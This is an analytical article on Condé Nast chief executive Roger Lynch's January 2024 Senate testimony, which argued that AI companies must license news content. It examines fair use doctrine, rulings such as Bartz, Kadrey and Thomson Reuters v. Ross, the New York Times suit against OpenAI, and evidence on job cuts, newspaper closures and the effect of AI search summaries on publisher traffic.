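# Roger Lynch's January 2024 Senate testimony on licensing news for AI

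## The hearing, the witness and the law in dispute

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, learn from huge quantities of human work, much of it journalism. By the start of 2024, publishers and AI companies were openly disputing whether the companies needed permission to use it. On 10 January 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject, titled "Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism". One of the witnesses was Roger Lynch, then chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast. He told the senators that AI companies were breaking the law by using publishers' articles without a licence, that many media companies would go out of business before the courts settled the question, and that Congress could fix the problem with one clarification of copyright law.

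### The hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Two weeks before the hearing, on 27 December 2023, The New York Times had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft for copyright infringement. Time magazine noted that OpenAI published a rebuttal on 8 January, two days before the hearing.

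Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley came to the hearing neutral. Blumenthal opened by accusing Meta, Google and OpenAI of training their models on the work of newspapers and authors without payment or credit. He named licensing among the measures he had in mind, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), a law firm memorandum written the next day. Hawley asked how "normal people" could protect their work and their data, according to his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images* (2024). Six Democrats and five Republicans took part, and Akin Gump recorded none of them defending the AI companies' reading of the law.

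The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) lists four witnesses, none sent by an AI company. Lynch testified alongside Danielle Coffey, president of the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,200 publishers; Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents local television and radio stations; and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York. LeGeyt (2024) said broadcasting accounted for nearly a third of all newsroom employees in 2019.

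Only Jarvis opposed making AI companies get licences. Jarvis (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, asked whether AI should have the same right journalists rely on every day to read other people's work and use what they learn from it. But he also called it irresponsible to use language models where facts matter. He worried that licences would push reliable news behind paywalls and that small competitors would be unable to pay for them.

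The industry's three witnesses all thought AI companies needed licences from publishers, but they disagreed about how much Congress needed to do. Axios (2024) had previewed the hearing as an industry call for Congress to require licences. LeGeyt called talk of legislation "premature" and thought current copyright law should suffice, though he too wanted clarity that it covered AI. Coffey (2024) also argued that existing law made the copying an infringement, and asked for rules forcing developers to disclose what they had used. Lynch wanted Congress to rule out fair use as a defence.

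All three wanted AI companies to have to ask publishers for permission, and publishers to be free to refuse or negotiate. None was asking for a compulsory licence, under which the law would let AI companies use articles at a set price whether or not the publisher agreed.

### Lynch and his interest

Condé Nast publishes magazines including The New Yorker, Vogue, Vanity Fair, Wired, GQ, Architectural Digest and Bon Appétit. In his written statement, which InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies* reprints in full, Lynch gave its audience as more than 300 million people a month. The company earns money from subscriptions, advertising, online retail and licensing. All four, he wrote, depend on people visiting its sites, so a chatbot that answers readers' questions without sending them to those sites threatens every source of income.

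His company therefore stood to gain financially from a licence requirement in two ways. It would collect fees for an archive it had already paid to produce, and it would have some leverage over services that keep readers away. Lynch openly wanted such deals, and told Hawley that no AI company had yet paid Condé Nast anything. The business was also shrinking. Tobitt (2024) reported in *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate* that Condé Nast cut at least 300 jobs in 2023, about 5% of its workforce.

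There was a further interest he did not mention. To show that technology firms themselves expect payment for their data, Lynch cited Reddit, the discussion site, which was demanding compensation from AI developers. Condé Nast's parent company, Advance Publications, held a large stake in Reddit. (Jarvis had an Advance connection too: he once ran its online arm.)

Lynch presented himself as a technology man more than a magazine man. "Disrupting deeply entrenched content distribution models is in my DNA," he wrote. Before Condé Nast, he had started Sling TV, which streams live television over the internet, and run Pandora, the music streaming service. Both businesses paid for the rights to what they carried, and he offered them as proof that a new technology can license its material and still prosper. They do show that licensing at scale is workable, but not whether AI companies need licences,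 which is the question in dispute. Nobody seriously doubted that Sling and Pandora needed the rights to the whole programmes and songs they delivered to customers.

The toymaker Mattel named Lynch its next chief executive on 30 September 2026. He had sat on its board since 2018, and Mattel expected him to start by 2 November. Condé Nast appointed a board member, Mike Perlis, as interim chief, according to KSL's *Mattel taps Condé Nast's Lynch as CEO Kreiz, who led brand revival*, a Reuters story.

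### Fair use

Copyright gives the owner of an article the exclusive right to copy it. The right covers the writer's wording and not the facts, so anyone may repeat what a newspaper has uncovered as long as they put it in their own words. Fair use, in section 107 of the US Copyright Act, is an exception that permits some copying without permission or payment. Congress gave criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, but none of these is automatically safe. When an owner sues, the copier has to make the case for fair use, and the court considers four factors:

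1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier is doing it for profit, and whether the use is transformative, meaning that the copy has a different purpose or character from the original.
2. The nature of the original work. It is easier to defend copying from a factual work than from a novel, which tells somewhat against news publishers.
3. The amount taken, measured against the whole, and whether the copier took the most important part.
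4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value. A copy that people read in place of the original does badly here.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together, case by case. A use can be fair even if it is profitable or harms the copyright holder. For example, a scathing review that quotes a book can be lawful even if it ruins the book's sales.

The AI companies rely on the first fair use factor. Weiss's *No excuse for AI to pilfer news content, media tells Senate* quotes a November 2023 filing in which OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that training was in line with precedents allowing technology innovators to use copyrighted works "in transformative ways". Lynch relied almost entirely on the fourth factor.

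### One article, three uses

An AI company can "use" an article in several ways, and the law may treat each differently. Lynch cited Patrick Radden Keefe's New Yorker reporting on the Sackler family and its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin as an example of what his magazines do. Suppose an AI company wants to use that reporting.

Training happens before any user is involved. The company's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, saves a copy of Keefe's article. Software then cuts the text into small pieces and has the model predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. It does the same with an immense number of other documents. The finished model is a very large collection of numbers and contains no file of the article, although a model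 can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them. Even if no user ever sees a sentence of the article, the company has made at least one full copy of it.

Output is the text the finished model shows a user, such as an answer to a question about how the Sacklers sold OxyContin. If the answer gives the facts in new wording, it raises little copyright concern. But if it follows Keefe's account closely, sentence after sentence, or repeats his sentences word for word, which engineers call regurgitation, it may be a second infringement, separate from any in training.

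If Keefe publishes a new article this morning, a model trained last year won't contain anything from it. With retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system runs a search when the user asks a question, fetches the article and gives the model its text along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text. Coffey used the other name for this practice, "grounding". The system needs no training on the article, and the user gets the reporting without opening The New Yorker's site.

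Lynch objected to the claim that RAG is "just search". A traditional search engine shows a snippet and a link, which he compared to a teaser, and the reader clicks through for the rest. A RAG answer can be complete, and the user can ask follow-up questions without leaving. That difference matters to a publisher that depends on visits, though Lynch offered no measurement of how much traffic is lost.

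RAG also complicates the usual reply to publishers, that they can opt out. Tobitt noted that Google and Microsoft's Bing had explained how publishers could do so without vanishing from search results. In *Questions for the Record*, Lynch said Condé Nast blocked Google's AI training crawler on all its sites but let Google's ordinary search crawler through, even past the paywalls, because readers would not otherwise find the articles. Google's consumer AI mixed search results with generated text, so paywalled material could still turn up in its answers. By his account, the opt-out worked for future training but did little to prevent retrieval.

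Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who also sat at the 2024 hearing, has since made the same distinction. In a question reproduced in *Written Response to Questions from the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Lee, 2025), she singled out news summaries that AI systems produce by scraping journalism in real time and called them "not highly transformative".

### The written statement

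Lynch began by describing his magazines' work and his own career, then accused AI companies of building their tools with "stolen goods". He wrote that they copied and displayed his company's articles to compete with it. He rejected the companies' comparison of their tools to a person who learns by reading. He argued that chatbots often displayed material plainly derived from what they had taken in, and that a person who did that for profit would need a licence too.

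Lynch then turned to misinformation. AI tools invent things and sometimes attribute them to real publications, which damages the publication and, he feared, trust in all of them. He made two smaller requests in response. AI companies should have to disclose when no human has reviewed an output, and they should make sure they do not attribute material to his brands that the brands did not create. Near the end, he also asked the Senate to confirm an Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, who advises the administration on enforcing such rights, because the post had been empty since 2021. Judging by Akin Gump's account, no senator discussed any of these requests with him at the hearing.

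His main remedy was for AI companies to license and pay for publishers' work, both for training and for output. He called this "already the law" but asked Congress in the same statement to remove any doubt about it because, he said, more than 20 lawsuits were pending and the technology companies were counting on the cost and delay of litigation to avoid negotiating. Some had told Condé Nast that they thought its content should be free.

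Lynch then argued that reporting is expensive and that what he called "tools of replacement" threatened the website visits that pay for it. He said opting out came too late for articles the companies had already used. He also argued that large-scale licensing was practical, citing ASCAP and BMI in music and Getty Images and Shutterstock in photography.

He then raised fair use by name for the first time, starting with evidence of harm. Google, Amazon and Meta took more than 60% of digital advertising revenue, and publishers in the US, UK and Canada had cut at least 8,000 journalism jobs in 2023. He also cited a study estimating that Facebook and Google Search would owe US news publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year under a bill then before Congress. "And this was all before AI," he wrote. That was meant to make the danger sound worse, but it also means that these figures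 describe an industry in trouble for older reasons and are not evidence of what AI had done to it.

### Three records

Lynch made his case in a written statement and in spoken answers at the hearing. The answers are in the official 90-page transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee issued as S. Hrg. 118-439. Time and Tobitt quote some of them directly. Akin Gump covered the whole session in paraphrase, so the wording in its account is the law firm's.

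Lynch made some of his best-known points only during questioning. In his statement, he had called litigation slow and too expensive for many publishers. When Blumenthal asked about smaller publishers, he predicted that "many, many" media companies would close before the Supreme Court ruled. He also told the senators during questioning that opt-outs now mainly protect companies that have already trained their models, because they keep the same material from newer rivals.

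The third record contains Lynch's written replies to 17 questions that Hawley sent after the hearing. Several questions concern Condé Nast's dependence on Google and Meta, and Lynch admitted he feared they would retaliate against his business if negotiations failed. Asked about OpenAI's description of regurgitation as a "rare bug", he replied that Condé Nast had many examples across several of its brands, but gave none.

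Much of the rest of Lynch's replies repeats his January statement almost word for word, but he changed some claims. In the statement he wrote that AI tools keep "complete copies" of the works they train on. In the replies he wrote that they keep "copies", and he conceded that models "encode in new and unique ways". He also asserted in the statement that the law is "clear" that a use is not fair if it harms the market for the original. In the replies he wrote only that fair use was designed for purposes, such as criticism and research, that do not harm that market.

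## Whether unlicensed AI training is fair use

Lynch never set out his fair use argument step by step, but his written statement and later replies contain one. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies copy publishers' articles without permission.
2. Their models do not learn as people do, but keep copies and recombine them.
3. The resulting products compete with the publishers.
4. Copying that harms the market for the original is not fair use.
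5. So AI companies need a licence.

Lynch's argument doesn't strictly depend on his claim about learning. If copying that harms the market is never fair, how a model stores the text it was trained on doesn't matter. He made the claim to answer, in advance, the AI companies' comparison of their models to human readers.

The dispute is over whether AI companies needed permission to copy works for training. Almost nobody denies that they copied them. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a statement it filed in The New York Times' lawsuit in September 2026, but it still described training as a process that involves copying the works. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement.

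### What models keep

Lynch's claim that AI tools "maintain complete copies" of what they train on is wrong as a general description, but models can memorise some of their training text. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. The largest models they tested had not memorised most books, in whole or in part.

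Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran a similar test on commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. They recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from xAI's Grok 3 and only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Both studies looked at books, and a novel widely quoted online is much easier to memorise than a magazine feature that sits on one site, so the percentages are weak evidence about Condé Nast's archive. Models can reproduce very little of less famous books. When a group of authors sued Meta, Meta's expert could get no more than 50 words of any of their books out of Llama.

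Memorisation matters legally because a model that can reproduce a whole work may itself count as a copy of it. But a company whose model has memorised nothing still needs a defence for the copies it made in training.

Jarvis told the senators that newspapers and broadcasters could not function without the right to read and learn, which doesn't depend on how models store text. He is plainly right about the use of facts. But an AI company first copies the whole story, which a reporter reading a rival's work doesn't normally do.

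The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning in a May 2025 report. It argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, and that a student could not claim fair use for copying every book in a library just because she wanted to learn from them.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about the comparison the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Judge William Alsup said their complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

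Yet both judges found training highly transformative and ruled that it was fair use on the evidence before them. So even if Lynch is right that models don't learn as people do, a court could still find that the first fair use factor favors the AI developer.

### Which losses count

Lynch's original claim that the law is "clear" on market harm was too strong, though it had some legal support. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court called the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm, "undoubtedly the single most important". The Nation, a political magazine, had printed quotations from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, and Time then cancelled a deal to run an extract. The Nation lost even though it was reporting news, which makes the case a strong precedent for publishers.

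Nine years later the Court qualified it in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. The justices held that judges must weigh all four factors together. They also held that copyright recognises the harm done by a copy that takes the original's place, but not the harm done by a parody that destroys demand for a song by ridiculing it. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, reads *Campbell* as barring judges from treating the fourth factor as supreme (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

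The Court in *Campbell* still sent the case back, partly because 2 Live Crew had offered no evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version, which the song's owner could have licensed. A company that relies on fair use therefore has to address the markets its copying might damage.

This distinction between losses is awkward for news publishers, because much of a news story's value lies in its facts. Suppose a chatbot explains in its own words what Patrick Radden Keefe found out about the Sacklers, and the reader then skips his article. The New Yorker has lost a visit, even though the chatbot's answer doesn't copy Keefe's writing. Lynch didn't separate the two kinds of loss when he complained that AI tools output the "substance" of articles, "sometimes verbatim, sometimes paraphrased". Even if he was right that AI products compete with his magazines, only part of that competition counts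 against fair use.

### The lost licence fee

Publishers can also point to the loss of licence fees that AI companies would have paid. The usual objection is that this argument is circular. A company owes a fee only if its use isn't fair, so the missing fee can't prove that the use was unfair. If it could, every unlicensed copier would cause harm by not paying, and the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

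The federal appeals court for New York has partly avoided this circularity. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) concerned an oil company scientist who photocopied journal articles for his files. The court counted the publishers' lost licensing fees as market harm because companies could already buy permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, which Lynch cited in his statement as evidence that licensing works. But the court limited this to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and it has since refused to count lost fees for transformative uses. The fourth factor therefore can't settle the matter on its own, because whether lost fees count depends partly on whether training is transformative, the question Lynch said least about.

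Neither California judge counted lost licensing fees against fair use. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in licences for training, and Chhabria relied on the circularity objection. The Copyright Office was closer to Lynch's position, because it thought lost fees should weigh against fair use where licences for training are available or likely to become available, but not where licensing is impractical. On that approach, each deal a publisher signs slightly strengthens the next publisher's case. But the Office didn't endorse Lynch's blanket rule. It concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

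### Market dilution

Chhabria suggested a different argument for copyright owners. Even if a model never copies a book in its output, people can use it to flood the market with competing books, and this "market dilution" might undermine the incentive to write. He thought AI companies would therefore "generally need to pay" for training material. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had barely argued the point and had no useful evidence of it. His discussion of market dilution wasn't necessary to the result, so it isn't binding. The Copyright Office endorsed a similar theory, and creators' groups defended it in the AI Coalition for Data Integrity brief in a later case.

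The theory would help Lynch because it doesn't require any copied sentences in the output. One serious weakness is that copyright has never protected a novelist from competition by other people's novels, and Chhabria himself acknowledged that indirect harm of this kind had "never made a difference in a case before". The Justice Department argued that if dilution were a legal harm, Joan Didion should have been liable to Hemingway each time she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked. The comparison leaves out scale, which was Chhabria's whole concern, but it shows how far the theory departs from ordinary copyright.

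The dilution argument may also apply less well to news than to fiction, because a chatbot can write any number of spy novels but can't report from Ukraine. It can, however, flood the market with rewritten news, which is closer to the competition Lynch complained about.

### The Ross ruling

On 29 September 2026, the copyright owner won the first federal appeal on whether AI training is fair use. The case concerned Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build an AI search engine to answer plain-language legal questions.

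Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross trained its program on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

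Ross advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In the opinion's opening summary, the judges based their fair use holding on Ross's desire to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

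The summary doesn't mention lost licence fees. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further and counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) also wrote that wisdom "does not always find me" and revised his own 2023 ruling in the case.

How much this helps news publishers is debatable. The appeals court noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Bibas had made the same distinction, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Thomson Reuters had made it too, in a brief accepting that in other circumstances "such copying is a fair use", as quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach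 Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, added that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with its source than the big AI companies do with theirs.

Ross lost even though its users saw judicial opinions, which anyone may copy, and not Westlaw's headnotes. The ruling weakens the argument that training is safe as long as the product never displays the copied text. Its reasoning could extend to a news chatbot if a court came to see the chatbot as a direct competitor that uses articles for much the same purpose as a newspaper does. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, drew that lesson for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Lawyers expected other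 courts to test the decision's reach almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The case closest to Lynch's complaint is the one The New York Times filed two weeks before he testified. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now hearing it with related suits. On 4 September 2026 the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked him for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

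The Times argued that the companies had copied its work on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. It denied that training is transformative. It also argued that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't apply, because the authors in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books. It said Stein should instead follow the Supreme Court and his own appeals court.

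OpenAI relied on those two rulings. It added that copyright doesn't cover the facts in news reports, and cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers don't replace the Times' articles. Microsoft made similar claims for its Copilot assistant. In October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations replied that the companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles.

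Both sides know that the evidence on substitution may decide the case, and the publishers' side has already had one setback over evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

The Justice Department told Stein that fair use requires a judge to examine each use separately, so training should be considered apart from output. It argued that training copies articles to find statistical patterns in language, a very different purpose from informing readers, and that training can't replace an article because it shows nothing to the public. If a chatbot later reproduces an article, the department said, the judge should treat that as a separate use.

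The department applies this inconsistently. It counts the good that people do with a model's output, such as drafting stories and analysing information, as a public benefit of training, but it calls harm from output "simply not relevant" to training.

Sag agreed with most of the filing, including its rejection of market dilution. He is not neutral, since he and four other law professors had filed a brief attacking Bibas' fair use analysis as "unsound", according to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*. But Sag thought the department's separation of training from output was "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He wrote that it would be artificial to say the model's output revealed nothing about the purpose of the copying. By contrast, he thought a few passages of Times articles,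 coaxed out of ChatGPT under abnormal conditions, proved very little about training. His position seems better than the department's, and it makes it important how often a model copies text in ordinary use.

Stein doesn't have to follow the department. Ross had put the same filing before the Third Circuit, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported, but still lost. On 2 November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for Stein's decision, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Three days later, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) described the wider fair use question as unsettled too.

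### Three uses under Lynch's rule

Lynch wanted Congress to declare that using copyrighted content with commercial generative AI "is not fair use and requires a license". Such a declaration would treat at least three quite different situations the same way.

The AI company's fair use case is strongest if its model trains on Keefe's Sackler article and never repeats any of it. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both support that case. The publisher would need to persuade a court to accept market dilution or the lost licence fee as market harm, or to extend *Ross* to generative AI. How the company got the article could also matter. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's library of pirated books separately from training and did not find it to be fair use.

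If a chatbot uses RAG to summarise an article Keefe published this morning, the company can't say that it is only extracting patterns from language, because it wants that article for its content. The Copyright Office thought RAG less likely to be transformative when it summarises works such as news articles instead of linking to them. The Justice Department confined its argument to training, so it offers little help here. But the publisher still faces the rule that copyright doesn't protect facts. If the summary uses none of Keefe's expression, the publisher's best claim may concern the copy the system made when it fetched the article, rather than the answer the user saw. Lynch's case looks stronger for RAG than for training, but it is far from certain.

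Verbatim output is the easiest case for the publisher. If a chatbot gives a reader most of Keefe's article word for word, it is offering a substitute in the sense used in *Campbell*, and even the Justice Department accepted that such a use may not be transformative. How often this happens and what should follow remain in dispute. OpenAI accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to repeat its articles. The department argued that a "tiny sliver" of such outputs could not justify a remedy that shuts off chatbot answers in general, let alone training. On that view, a publisher could win a claim over ChatGPT's copy of its article and still have no right to charge for the training.

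## Whether publishers could survive the wait for the courts

When Blumenthal asked about smaller publishers, Lynch predicted that "many, many" media companies would go out of business before the courts were done. Tobitt quotes him describing a case that goes to court, to appeal, back to court, to appeal again and perhaps to the Supreme Court. In his written statement, Lynch had already complained that litigation was slow and costly, and said that the big technology companies know time is on their side.

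Lynch gave no number or deadline, so his prediction is hard to test. It has three parts: the courts will be slow, publishers will fail while they wait, and unlicensed AI use will be one of the causes. Lynch did not state the third part in that answer, but his argument depends on it, because if publishers are failing for other reasons, their failures are a poor argument for changing copyright law.

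### How long the courts have taken

Lynch was right that the courts would be slow. These are the main dates so far:

- **27 December 2023:** The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- **10 January 2024:** Lynch testifies.
- **June 2025:** Two California judges rule on AI training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.
- **3 September 2026:** The Justice Department files its brief supporting OpenAI.
- **4 September 2026:** The Times, OpenAI and Microsoft ask Judge Stein for summary judgment.
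- **29 September 2026:** The Third Circuit decides the *Ross* appeal, three years after the trial judge's first ruling in that case.
- **October 2026:** News organisations file their opposition to OpenAI's and Microsoft's fair use arguments, as Law360 reported.
- **2 November 2026:** Publishers are still waiting for Stein's ruling, according to Rijo.

Almost three years after the Times sued, no judge has decided whether OpenAI's use of the newspaper's articles was fair. Axios expected Stein to rule within months on whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. The losing side will almost certainly appeal, so a Supreme Court decision before 2028 looks unlikely, and the Court may never take the case.

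The cost of suing is harder to judge. In *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, Tobitt (2026) counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023 and about six against the AI search company Perplexity. Many of the plaintiffs are large, including CNN, the Chicago Tribune and Encyclopaedia Britannica, which fits Lynch's view that small publishers can't afford to sue. But a publisher doesn't always have to wait for a final judgment. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

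### Job cuts and closures

Lynch's figure of at least 8,000 journalism jobs cut in 2023 came from the trade publication Press Gazette, which has since counted far fewer. Tobitt (2026) explained in *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US* that about 2,000 of the 2023 cuts were in Canada, which the later counts leave out. Those counts should therefore be compared with about 6,000. She also warned that her tally relies mainly on announcements by larger companies, so the true totals are probably much higher.

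Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its count of news job cuts halved between 2024 and 2025, according to Media Confidential's *Over 17,000 Media Jobs Slashed in 2025* (2025), and rose by 9% in 2026, as Blumenfeld (2026) reported in the firm's *Challenger Report*. The best source on newspaper closures is the annual count of US newspapers by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Poynter (2025) gives Medill's figures for 2024 and 2025, and Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) gives the rate for 2026.

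| Year | UK and US journalism jobs cut (Press Gazette) | US news jobs cut, January to November (Challenger) | US newspapers closed in the year before each autumn report (Medill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 6,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | at least 3,875 | 4,537 | 130 |
| 2025 | at least 3,434 | 2,254 | 136 |
| 2026 | – | 2,450 | nearly three a week |

The two counts of job cuts are inconsistent for 2024, because Challenger found more in the US alone than Press Gazette found in both countries. But both counts fell in 2025, which would be surprising if AI were steadily destroying the industry.

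This year has been worse. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) lists hundreds of cuts at The Washington Post, a third of its staff, and more than 90 at the local newspaper chain McClatchy. The BBC plans to cut about 2,000 jobs across the whole corporation.

But Lynch predicted closures, and a company that lays people off has usually survived. Medill's figures seem at first to support him, adding up to roughly 400 newspaper closures in three years. Most of the papers that closed in the 2025 count belonged to small chains and independent owners, the kind of publisher Blumenthal had asked about. In the 2026 count, the number of counties that had lost their last local source of news rose by 26 to 238, the largest yearly increase in at least five years.

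But newspapers were closing at a similar rate long before chatbots. The US has lost nearly 3,500 in two decades, or about 175 a year, more than closed in either the 2024 or the 2025 count. Fortune (2025) reported that newspaper employment fell from about 365,000 to 92,000 over the same period. Anyone who predicted in January 2024 that many newspapers would close within three years was going to be right, with or without AI. (A closed newspaper isn't always a failed company, either. Paddock Publications alone shut more than a dozen papers in June 2026.)

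The faster closures of 2026 might reflect a new problem. Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) reports that online audiences are shrinking dramatically, and some employers now blame this for layoffs. Future, which publishes TechRadar and Tom's Guide, attributed cuts in October to falling search traffic. USA Today's owner told staff that platforms were increasingly keeping users on their own services. The Washington Post's executive editor cited several factors, including a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI, according to Pew Research Center.

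Executives have a reason to blame Google for layoffs instead of their own decisions. Other employers gave reasons unrelated to AI. Hyphen, a site about Muslim life in Europe, closed because its parent company stopped funding it. Our Dogs, a British weekly founded in 1895, blamed falling advertising, higher employment costs and a rival magazine planned by the Royal Kennel Club.

### What AI answers do to clicks

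Weiss recorded that Jarvis asked at the hearing for "rational proof of harms". Lynch had little to offer, partly because the harm he feared had barely begun. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that visits from search engines to 30 newspaper sites held steady for the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These visits began to fall only after May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that now often appear above its search results. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the timing alone can't show how much of the fall the summaries caused.

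In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, which The Pew Charitable Trusts funds, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview about 1% of the time.

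Searches that produce an overview may differ from those that don't. They may include more simple questions, such as those one sentence can answer, and people might not have clicked on a result anyway. The Pew team adjusted for the length and form of each query and still found a significant difference, but did not claim that overviews caused it. The team collected the result pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

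Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran the experiment needed to settle this. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google on a desktop and had each install a Chrome extension. The extension randomly assigned each person to use Google unchanged, Google with every AI Overview hidden, or AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. It then recorded what they did for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. The Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works, funded the study.

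Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which suggests that the overviews caused the drop. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. AI Mode seemed to reduce clicks even more, but that result is only suggestive because so many people dropped out of the group.

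The experiment is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites, but weaker evidence about publishers' finances. The 38% figure applies only to searches with an overview, covers websites of every kind, and excludes readers who type in a newspaper's address or open its app.

Publishers' own reports suggest a smaller overall loss. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, surveyed its members and found that their visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which cites the survey, adds that publishers reporting a fall outnumbered those reporting a gain by two to one. A loss of that size could put a financially weak publisher out of business. But nobody has shown how many closures it caused, and Zhao and Berman found no drop in newsroom hiring relative to other jobs.

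These studies also complicate Lynch's remedy. The lost clicks come from what Google shows the reader, and an AI Overview works much like RAG. If Congress banned only unlicensed training, Google could train its model entirely on licensed text, then fetch that morning's New Yorker article to answer a reader's question about it, and the magazine would still lose the visit.

Lynch avoided this problem by asking for licences for output as well as training. But a licence would pay the publisher for the missed visit without bringing the reader back. Agarwal and Sen point out that such payments may replace some advertising income but not the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber.

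### The advertising share and the $11.9 billion

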